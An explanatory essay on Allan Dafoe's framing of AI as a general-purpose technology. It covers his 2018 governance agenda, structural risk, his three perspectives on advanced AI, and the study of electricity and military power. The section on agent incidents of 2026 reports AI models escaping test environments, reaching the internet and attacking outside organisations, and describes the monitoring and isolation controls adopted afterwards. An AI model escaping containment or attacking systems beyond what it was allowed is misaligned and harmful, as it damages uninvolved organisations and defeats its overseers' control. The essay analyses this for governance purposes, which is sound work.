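# Allan Dafoe's use of the idea of general-purpose technology in AI governance

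## General-purpose technology and transformative AI in the 2018 research agenda

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studies the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use it. He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which in 2018 was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and he now works at Google DeepMind. Since 2018 he has described AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power and electricity, and has used that comparison to describe the problems that AI governance must solve. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda of some fifty pages, sets out those problems and opens by calling AI "a potent general purpose technology".

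### What economists mean by the term

The concept comes from economics. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper published as a journal article in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that a few key technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth. They gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely examples from the past, and semiconductors and computers as examples from their own time. Many sectors use such a technology as an input, and it has a great deal of room for technical improvement. It also brings what they called innovational complementarities, meaning that advances in the technology make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it.

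The third feature is also a reason to expect markets to handle these technologies badly. A better motor makes redesigning a factory more worthwhile, and a redesigned factory creates demand for better motors, but the motor maker and the factory owner each collect only part of the gain they create. Economists call the rest an externality, meaning an effect of someone's action on others that the actor does not pay for or profit from. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both sides innovate "too little, too late" when they deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions.

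### The electrification of American factories

Factory electrification is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys connected these line shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the entire network turned from morning to night however many machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a room or the whole plant. When manufacturers first bought electric motors, in the 1880s and early 1890s, they generally replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. A single large motor in a textile mill might drive more than a thousand looms through the old shafts.

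This swap gained little, because power was a small part of production costs. Devine put electricity, or the fuel to generate it, at between about 0.5% and 3% of the total. Manufacturers then tried dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Even where power made up 3% of costs, that saving would lower total costs by less than 1%.

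The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes anywhere in the plant and put up lighter buildings, since the roof no longer had to carry the shafting. Individual motors cost more, because they often needed five to seven times the total capacity of one motor serving the same group. But Devine cites F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor who in 1901 summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

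Nothing similar appeared in the national figures for another two decades. The shares of horsepower in the table below are calculated from counts that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, and the productivity indexes are the ones Devine reports.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
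|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 55% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 82% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the installed power, but each unit of capital was producing less than it had twenty years earlier. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, calculated that manufacturing output relative to combined inputs of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause. They argue that the delay occurred because owners had no reason to scrap serviceable plants built around shafts, and because the price of power from utilities fell substantially only after 1914–17. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built plants designed for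 electricity.

In explaining the growth in productivity, David and Wright give as much attention to the end of mass immigration from Europe as to electricity. After immigration fell, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and firms began to hire more selectively and keep workers longer. Evidence from individual plants suggests that electrification also mattered in its own right. *Gains from factory electrification* finds that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

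### The agenda and its four catastrophes

Dafoe defined AI governance as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". In his account, AI safety deals with the technical question of how to build AI, while governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. To show what the field should prepare for, he described a scenario set one year ahead. A leading laboratory concludes that a big push would probably give it superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic areas, which might include cyber operations, persuasion or AI research itself. Nobody knows which capability will arrive first or how hard it will be to make the systems safe.

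The agenda has three research clusters, which Dafoe explained by analogy with building a new city. Work on the *technical landscape* is like finding out the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI could do, in what order its capabilities might appear, and how much safety would cost. Dafoe listed the range of views on that cost at the time, from an "easy" case in which modest effort, perhaps 1 to 10% of development costs, prevents catastrophe, to a "hard or near impossible" case in which safety costs more than the development itself. *AI politics* corresponds to the rival aims of the city's developers, residents and businesses. It covers domestic politics, the international economy and international security, including the danger that countries racing for an advantage will neglect safety. *Ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan, which describes what the parties would build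 if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe considered this cluster the least developed.

He named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could move power away from publics and towards leaders.
- War between great powers, possibly nuclear. A state might attack preventively if AI promised a large first-strike advantage or a sudden shift in power, and a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
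- Broadly superhuman AI systems that are not fully aligned with human values, which could lead to human extinction or some other permanent loss.
- The erosion of values through competition. Each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between what it ultimately cares about and what it must do to keep its power and wealth.

Misalignment is one of the four. The other three could arise even if AI systems did exactly what their operators wanted, so research confined to the alignment problem, that of building AI agents that pursue what the people they act for intend, would not address them. Dafoe described all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible and that cross borders and generations. Whereas the economists worried that markets would bring too little innovation around a general-purpose technology, Dafoe worried that competition would bring too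 much, too fast and with too little care.

Dafoe drew from this diagnosis the strong claim that building the right institutions is plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the four risks. The way the harms arise gives good reason to think such institutions are necessary. It is harder to reconcile the claim that they are sufficient with his own list of views on safety. If the "hard or near impossible" view is right, institutions can provide more time and encourage caution, but somebody still has to find the technical solution.

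Dafoe was also still concerned with superintelligence. The agenda has a chapter on AI safety, and the one book he recommended as an overview of the field is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about AI far more capable than humans and how to control it. In the safety chapter, though, he noted a "relatively neglected" kind of risk that comes from competition among many agents and can arise without an accident or misuse. This was an early version of what he later called structural risk.

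### How much work each concept does

The idea of a general-purpose technology is prominent in the opening line but has only a small role in the rest of the text. The phrase "general purpose" occurs four times, once in the abstract. Dafoe then uses it in another sense, when he lists "general purpose applications" among the advances that might make progress sudden. The other two uses are in questions for other researchers. The first is about what lessons the "partial analogies" of computerisation, electrification and industrialisation offer for the international economy. The second, on technology races, is about how these analogies fail. Dafoe does not cite Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. In 2018 he thought the comparison with electricity was worth studying, but he had not yet built an argument on it.

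One part of the economists' reasoning about general-purpose technologies appears in the agenda without that name. In a footnote, Dafoe models progress as the smallest of several inputs, f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), so improving one input achieves nothing while another is missing. If X is the electric motor, Y the factory layout and Z cheap power from a utility, raising X from 0 to 1 while Y and Z stay at 0 leaves output at 0. This is roughly what happened to the mill that replaced its engine but kept its shafts. Dafoe uses the model to explain how AI capabilities might jump when the last missing input arrives, and it also accounts for the long wait beforehand.

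The introduction bases its argument on a different concept, transformative AI. This is reasonable because an agenda about extreme risks needs some measure of how large a technology's effects will be. The term "general-purpose technology" describes how a technology spreads through an economy, but not how large the result will be. Economists have applied it to lasers, railways and the factory system as well as to electricity, and David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

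### Where to set the threshold

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, had already defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version gave three conditions, any one of which was sufficient. AI systems could perform, unaided, all the work of the scientists who develop a technology that drives such a transition. They could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of human labour. Or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition. He meant the term to be broader than artificial general intelligence, since a system that outperforms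 people in only a few domains could be enough. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean a much smaller change than Karnofsky intended.

Dafoe defined transformative AI more broadly than Karnofsky, as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". In a footnote he explained that other writers had used the word for everything from Karnofsky's revolutions down to the "mundane reorganization of industries", and that he wanted an intermediate magnitude. He argued that a broader concept would let the field contribute to, and learn from, the wider discussion of AI, most of which is not about revolutions. It would also keep researchers alert to small beginnings, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to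 most people. He acknowledged that the broader concept might also take attention away from the most important impacts and dilute the field's efforts.

In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that authors used the term ambiguously and for changes of different sizes, which made transformative AI hard to forecast or communicate about. They asked what would count as a radical change in Dafoe's wording. In their own test, they first look for a practically irreversible change in some important part of life, then consider how broad and extreme it is. The first version of the paper had two levels of change, and a later version has three. *Narrowly transformative* AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. *Transformative* AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *Radically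 transformative* AI brings change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The middle level links transformative AI to general-purpose technology, because its historical models are general-purpose technologies.

Dafoe's definition is still open to the objection, although it is less empty than its wording alone suggests, because his introduction offers a benchmark of changes in welfare, wealth or power comparable to "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". But those two events are at opposite ends of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, so his term covers all three levels. It sets a minimum but gives little indication of which level he means in a given passage. Their comparison of definitions also shows that this minimum changed in 2019, when Dafoe and Baobao Zhang defined transformative AI by the industrial revolution alone. A low and rather vague minimum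 does limited harm when choosing research topics, which was the purpose in 2018, but it does more harm when someone has to estimate the probability of transformative AI.

Dafoe wrote in the agenda that AI experts saw a chance of roughly 10% within ten years, and 25% within twenty, of AI capabilities that could radically transform welfare, wealth or power. According to his footnote, these figures are the median answers to a survey question about a far more demanding milestone, AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. Much less capable systems could meet his definition of transformative AI, so the figures are only a lower bound on the probability the same experts would have given it. Dafoe also cautioned that the respondents were not known to be well calibrated or to be experts at forecasting.

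## Structural risk and the contrast with superintelligence, 2019–2020

In 2019 Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, gave the name "structural risk" to the danger that Dafoe had called "relatively neglected" the year before. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) begins with the two categories that most analysts used at the time. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses AI unethically, in the clearest cases with malicious intent, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

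### The last step before a harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty. Both categories also imply that a single agent could have prevented the harm. Either a malicious user should have had better motives or less access, or an engineer should have been more patient, competent or careful.

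Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped cause the war and widen it because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways had this effect even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

To tell such cases apart, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking whether the risk would remain about the same if one actor behaved better. If it would, the cause lies in what social scientists call structure, the environment and incentives that people face. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Structural risk arises from the incentives and environment that AI creates or is built in. To find it, an analyst might ask whether a technology makes defensive moves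 look like offensive ones, creates new trade-offs between safety and performance, or makes a competition seem winner-take-all.

### Two directions of cause

AI can change the structure in which people act. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack, and some analysts feared that AI would weaken this ability by helping a rival to track missiles, submarines and command systems. A state that expected to lose its weapons would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. They saw similar mechanisms in cyber operations, where states may feel pressure to break into each other's networks first, and in the economy, where AI might favour large firms or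 make it more profitable to collect personal data.

Structure can also change how people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

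The Uber case illustrates structural causes well, but it does not clearly pass the one-actor test. If Uber's engineers had left the braking on, the pedestrian would probably have lived. The case passes only if one asks a wider question, such as how likely fatal crashes were across an industry in which every firm faced similar pressure. The result therefore depends on whether one asks about a particular event or a general level of risk, and also on the number of actors. One careful hiker makes little difference on a slope with hundreds of hikers, but if only two states can threaten each other's submarines, restraint by either could matter a great deal, provided the other believed in it.

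Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that some risks need collective remedies. Within a country, legislatures, courts and regulators can change the incentives of all firms at once, although regulators often lack money and expertise. No comparable authority exists between countries. They cited Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. To avoid that outcome by agreement, states would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw lines, and have the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that states can sometimes manage this, at least for a while.

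### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In September 2020 Dafoe connected structural risk to the idea of general-purpose technology in his essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He wrote it mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's distant future. Many of them had come to AI governance through what he called the superintelligence perspective, which centres on keeping an AI agent vastly more capable than humans aligned and controlled. He presented two other perspectives alongside it.

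One perspective imagines an ecology of many AI systems, some of which might be like agents and others more like services or corporations. Dafoe's examples were Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace humans economically without any single moment of takeover, and Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, which predicts many superhuman but narrow services in place of one general agent. Another perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Dafoe thought this was the closest of the three to how most economists and policy analysts see AI. It holds that even "mundane" AI could matter enormously, because cheaper sensors, better robots and digital records of behaviour can change the basic conditions of economic, military and political life.

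| | Superintelligence | Ecology of AI systems | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | One or a few agents vastly more capable than humans | Many systems, some like agents and some like services or corporations | A technology with uses across society, including quite ordinary systems |
| How harm arises | Developers lose control of a powerful agent, perhaps after cutting corners in a race | Competition among many systems gradually displaces humans | AI changes the balance of power, wealth and incentives among people and states |
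| Where to intervene | The groups most likely to build superintelligence, and their safety methods | Relations among AI systems, and the institutions around them | Existing institutions, such as those for arms control, competition and labour |
| Whose expertise is needed | AI safety researchers and the developers of the most advanced systems | A wider range of safety and governance researchers, with social scientists | Economists, political scientists and specialists in areas such as nuclear deterrence |

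The lower half of the table separates the last two columns more sharply than Dafoe did. When discussing what people should do, he mostly treated the ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives together. He argued that both spread risk over a broader range of scenarios and make it more likely that existing social systems will shape the outcome.

Dafoe's main example of structural risk was the combustion engine, whose harms include urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. He now used the comparison with earlier technologies to argue that it is hard to blame any one person or group for such harms, or to find a moment just beforehand when someone could have stepped in. He added that a technology's effects may be diffuse, uncertain, delayed and "hard to contract over". The last phrase recalls the economists' example of the motor maker and factory owner, though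 Dafoe was concerned with harms rather than lost gains.

The four harms do not support the argument equally well. Climate change fits best, because billions of small decisions add up to damage that no driver intends or could prevent alone. Blitzkrieg fits less well, because particular leaders decided to invade their neighbours and deserve the blame. But the engine changed what every state with an army could gain from a fast offensive, so a structural explanation of blitzkrieg can be correct without excusing anyone.

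Dafoe wrote that the general-purpose technology perspective and the superintelligence perspective are compatible, as is the third, and that someone who worries mainly about superintelligence still needs to anticipate the economy and international politics in which it would appear. In his view, the superintelligence perspective identifies a sufficient condition for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or other destruction of humanity's long-term potential) but not a necessary one, because a catastrophe could come about in other ways. He thought this perspective most useful if takeoff is fast, with AI going from modest to overwhelming capability in a short time, for instance by improving itself. The more weight people give to that scenario, the more sense it makes for them to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups at the cutting edge.

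The contrast is also only partial. Dafoe included competition between developers among the problems considered under the superintelligence perspective, because a developer in a winner-take-all race has a strong incentive to neglect safety. This incentive is a structural cause of accidents, and it would operate even if takeoff were fast. The perspectives differ most over what AI is and how many routes lead to disaster, and less over whether incentives matter.

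### Existential risk factors and the research portfolio

In the essay, Dafoe had to persuade readers who cared most about extinction to care about surveillance or market concentration too. He used the concept of an existential risk factor, something that raises existential risk indirectly. He compared it to smoking, since policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

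As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 5% if the great powers stay at peace and 10% if they go to war, and that the chance of war is 20%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. Eliminating the chance of war would reduce it to 5%, the same reduction as from a safety technique that directly removed one percentage point of risk.

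Besides the nuclear instability that he and Zwetsloot had already discussed, Dafoe described several routes of this kind, some of which could also end in catastrophe by themselves:

- A shift in power between states could create a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining one may prefer to fight early.
- Surveillance, winner-take-all markets and the displacement of workers could make the world more unequal and less democratic, and in the extreme case lock in bad values permanently.
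- Social media and mass manipulation could leave democracies less able to deliberate, and so less able to shape the development of advanced AI.

These mechanisms come without estimates, which limits how far they can guide a choice between projects. Almost any social problem might affect existential risk a little. The argument works only for problems that affect it a lot, and identifying them requires numbers like the invented ones above.

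Dafoe argued for a broad portfolio of research because nobody knew which dynamics would prove most important. He wanted the field to become a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island". But he acknowledged that this breadth makes setting priorities both harder and more important, since researchers can no longer dismiss most areas at the outset.

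Dafoe also estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its written answers, such as expertise, networks, and trusted advisers who are ready when a decision has to be made. He predicted that any detailed plan for the international control of AI would almost certainly fail if it were written many years ahead. His precedent was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard to anticipate the danger of an arms race. But the attempt at international control in 1945–46 depended on espionage, technical details and the personalities of a few negotiators, none of which Wells could have foreseen. If Dafoe was right, the case for a broad research portfolio is stronger, because when researchers can't predict the decisive problem, the field needs people with many kinds of knowledge. The portfolio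 is also harder to evaluate, since years of work could succeed while producing few findings.

### Objections to the category

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who thought structural risk deserved far more attention, later criticized the old dichotomy forcefully. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He expected developers to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them. He argued that calling the result an accident suggests nobody could have foreseen it, which absolves people who should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests someone wanted disaster, when almost nobody does. He thought most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

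Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the words can have the opposite effect. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

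Both are right about part of the problem, because what causes a harm and who is to blame for it are separate questions. A firm can be at fault for giving in to competitive pressure even when that pressure is the best target for policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test concerns only the best target for policy. If writers use the word "structural" to decide who is to blame, they turn a claim about remedies into an excuse.

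Steven Byrnes, also commenting on Krueger's post, defended a narrower distinction between an AI system that does what its designers intended and one that does something they never wanted. He had found that newcomers to the subject often assume that talk of extinction must refer to deliberate killing, so he thought the distinction was worth keeping. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. His example was a war in which each side's AI tries to win, as its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

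An earlier post by the same lead author and Jess Whittlestone, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, had raised a different difficulty. It drew on a talk by Zwetsloot and treated structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk, not as a fixed category. On this view, the Uber crash was partly an accident and also had structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Krueger recommended the post as a primer, but his claim about "the large majority" is about proportion. It makes more sense if it means that incentives are an important cause in most of the scenarios that worry him.

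The lead author later went further, writing in a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that the category mostly adds "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". The author argued that things go wrong because of malicious intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" one of them.

This simpler scheme keeps much of the 2019 argument. Incentives are still a cause in their own right, and the practical question remains whether one actor's improvement would be enough or everyone has to change together. But the scheme leaves out where the incentives come from. If a state escalates a crisis because it fears for its submarines, the scheme includes the incentive but not the fact that AI created it. The comparison with general-purpose technologies helps to explain this effect of the technology on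 the structure.

The scheme also has no obvious place for a technical problem that competent, careful and well-meaning people fail to solve, which is the main concern of the superintelligence perspective. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoided this gap with four categories: malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The AI race covers much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure, and rogue AIs are treated as a separate danger that exists even when their makers have good motives.

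### The agent incidents of 2026

The three perspectives can be applied to events in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dafoe wrote six years before these events, so applying his perspectives to them is an interpretation, not his own analysis.

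The superintelligence perspective offers the most direct account. The agents were far from superintelligent, but they went beyond their test environments, and keeping a capable agent within its limits is the central problem of that perspective. As this perspective would suggest, the remedies act close to the harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes stronger isolation of computers that run model-generated code, and monitoring that alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended this approach with safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

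An ecological reading also considers the relations between systems and organisations. A third company, Meta, disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, as the office of US Representative Ted Lieu reported in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The model reached the internet because an independent testing company made a mistake. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". If so, the safety of one laboratory will depend partly on how its systems interact with those of others.

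The general-purpose technology perspective draws attention to an externality. The agents' attacks harmed organisations that had no part in the tests, while the cost of preventing such harm falls on the developer. OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. A company that accepts these costs and delays alone may fall behind. OpenAI has made this argument itself, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already discussed a joint pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult.

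There is also evidence against a purely structural reading, since competition made restraint harder but not impossible. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer without waiting for its competitors. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training of its most advanced models again and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

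The one-actor test gives an ambiguous result. Since three companies had incidents, perfect containment at any one of them would not have prevented the incidents at the other two. This pattern is consistent with competition leading all three to neglect safety, but also with all three underestimating the same technical problem. In the Uber case, investigators learned why engineers had switched off the braking. OpenAI's August account contains no comparable evidence about motives. In it, OpenAI explains that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which could reflect an honest misjudgement, a wish to save money or both.

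The remedy depends on the answer, because better engineering could correct a shared misjudgement, but a shared incentive calls for rules that bind every developer. The European Union's AI Act contains such rules and lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but that legal experts have questioned whether the law extends that far.

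## How fast AI spreads and which countries gain: the electricity study of 2021

Several of the dangers that Dafoe described in 2020 begin with AI shifting power between states. The degree of danger depends on how fast power shifts and which states gain. In 2021 he took up both questions with Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford and a researcher at GovAI. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) used the history of electricity to explain how a general-purpose technology changes military strength. They thought scholars had focused too much on single weapons, and noted that a review of 60 cases of military innovation, drawn from 73 books and articles, did not mention electricity.

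Ding and Dafoe (2023) published a revised version, under almost the same title, in the *European Journal of International Security*. They shortened the theory and added evidence but kept the same argument.

### Three features and a hypothesis

Ding and Dafoe call the process a general-purpose military transformation. It starts with a technology that has many applications across the armed forces, such as computers, which are used in targeting, logistics and codebreaking. Many of these applications depend on further inventions, so nobody can foresee the total effect early on. The strategic consequences of nuclear fission were also hard to predict, but fission had essentially one military use, nuclear weapons.

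The technology also strengthens armed forces indirectly, by making the industries that supply them more productive. Its largest effects come late, because armed forces must train specialists, reorganise and wait for complementary inventions, much as manufacturers had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor.

Few technologies qualify as general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the screw, which a great many industries use, but only to fasten things together. Aircraft engines kept improving and made strategic bombing possible, but they too have limited uses. People speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army, but they have no such word for aircraft engines.

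Ding and Dafoe predicted from these features that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They called this the industrial dependency hypothesis in 2021 and made the same claim without the name in 2023. The civilian economy has far more uses for the technology than the military does, so it has most of the money, talent and new ideas.

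Ding and Dafoe argue that a country's civilian strength in a general-purpose technology affects every military application of that technology, and that this matters even among developed states. By contrast, a country's wealth, military culture or budget may explain why it adopts one particular weapon. Their hypothesis is narrower than the claim that rich countries have better armies.

### How electricity reached armed forces

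Observers in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons, such as destructive rays. Its main military uses turned out to be searchlights, the firing and control of guns, and above all communications. Even Bradley Fiske, an officer who led efforts to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Within fifteen years, British radio intelligence was tracking German communications at sea, and many later judged this the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats of the First World War.

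To measure the delay, Ding and Dafoe traced two electrical innovations, each in one service that adopted it early and another that adopted it late.

| Application | First introduced | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, British fleet | 1904–05, Russo-Japanese War | 1914, Royal Navy's global network, still patchy |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with little effect | 1938, German air force fully equipped |
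| Electric firing of guns in navies | Early 1870s, British navy | 1914–18, First World War | 1914, about half the British battle fleet |
| Electric firing of guns in armies | 1950s, General Electric's minigun | 1960s, Vietnam War | 1960s, 10,000 miniguns for US forces |

Shortages of skilled workers and resistance to reorganisation slowed adoption. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills could earn about $100. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

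The dates show a long delay for only some applications. Naval radio took 14 years to go from the first equipped fleet to a global network. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. Submarines therefore spread at about the same pace, although Ding and Dafoe offer them as an example of a short delay. Electricity looks slow when one includes later uses, such as aircraft radio in the 1930s and radar in the 1940s. A general-purpose technology can therefore take half a century to transform armed forces while some of its applications matter much sooner.

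The evidence for the indirect route through industry comes from mass production. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Individual electric motors helped make this production possible, but the totals also reflect the size of the economies, and Ding and Dafoe do not isolate the share due to electricity. In a footnote to the 2021 version, they mention a study of five industrial countries that casts doubt on how much electrification raised productivity, along with later research that supports a general gain.

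### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe tested the hypothesis about who gains by comparing Britain with Russia. Both were great powers before the First World War, and other states thought Russian military strength was growing quickly. But Britain had a much stronger civilian electrical industry. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

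British forces used wireless communication and electric fire control effectively during the war. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans defeated the Russian army and captured 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages, so the Germans had access to their marching orders.

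The Russian military had sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and its navy pioneered radio jamming in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers for parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off these imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

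These facts fit the hypothesis, but also a simpler explanation, that Russia was poorer than Britain and its armed forces were worse at adopting anything new. Ding and Dafoe used the case of submarines to rule this out. Submarines arrived in the same period and also disrupted warfare, but they were not a general-purpose technology. If poverty, military culture or poor organisation were the cause, Russia should have lagged just as badly in adopting submarines.

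Before the First World War, the Russian navy had 18 diesel-electric submarines, some of them as good as any abroad. Russia also launched the world's first submarine minelayer, in 1912. During the war, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic, and Russian boats of the Bars class sank eight there in 1916–17. Russia's civilian shipbuilding industry was weak, but this mattered less because submarines needed only a narrow group of skilled people.

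This comparison makes general incompetence a weak explanation, but it does less to rule out general poverty. A poor state can concentrate its best engineers and a large budget on 18 boats, but not on every unit in a mass army. Russia might have struggled to supply any equipment that the whole army needed, electrical or not. The submarine was also not entirely separate from electrification, since Russia depended on Germany for diesel-electric engines.

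A better test would compare two rich countries with unequal electrical industries, because Ding and Dafoe claim that the effect holds among developed states. The US Navy was slow to adopt radio for reasons unrelated to a lack of electrical firms, which suggests that a strong industry is not enough by itself. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case limits what they can conclude. They also caution that AI differs from electricity, for instance because some AI systems act autonomously, and that military competition today may differ from that of the late nineteenth century.

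### Whether AI will narrow military gaps

Other political scientists had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Ding and Dafoe quote Daniel Drezner, who argued in 2019 that general-purpose technology has a greater levelling effect than "prestige tech" such as space programmes. In his view, it spreads quickly from leaders to laggards because private firms dominate its development and the fixed costs are relatively low.

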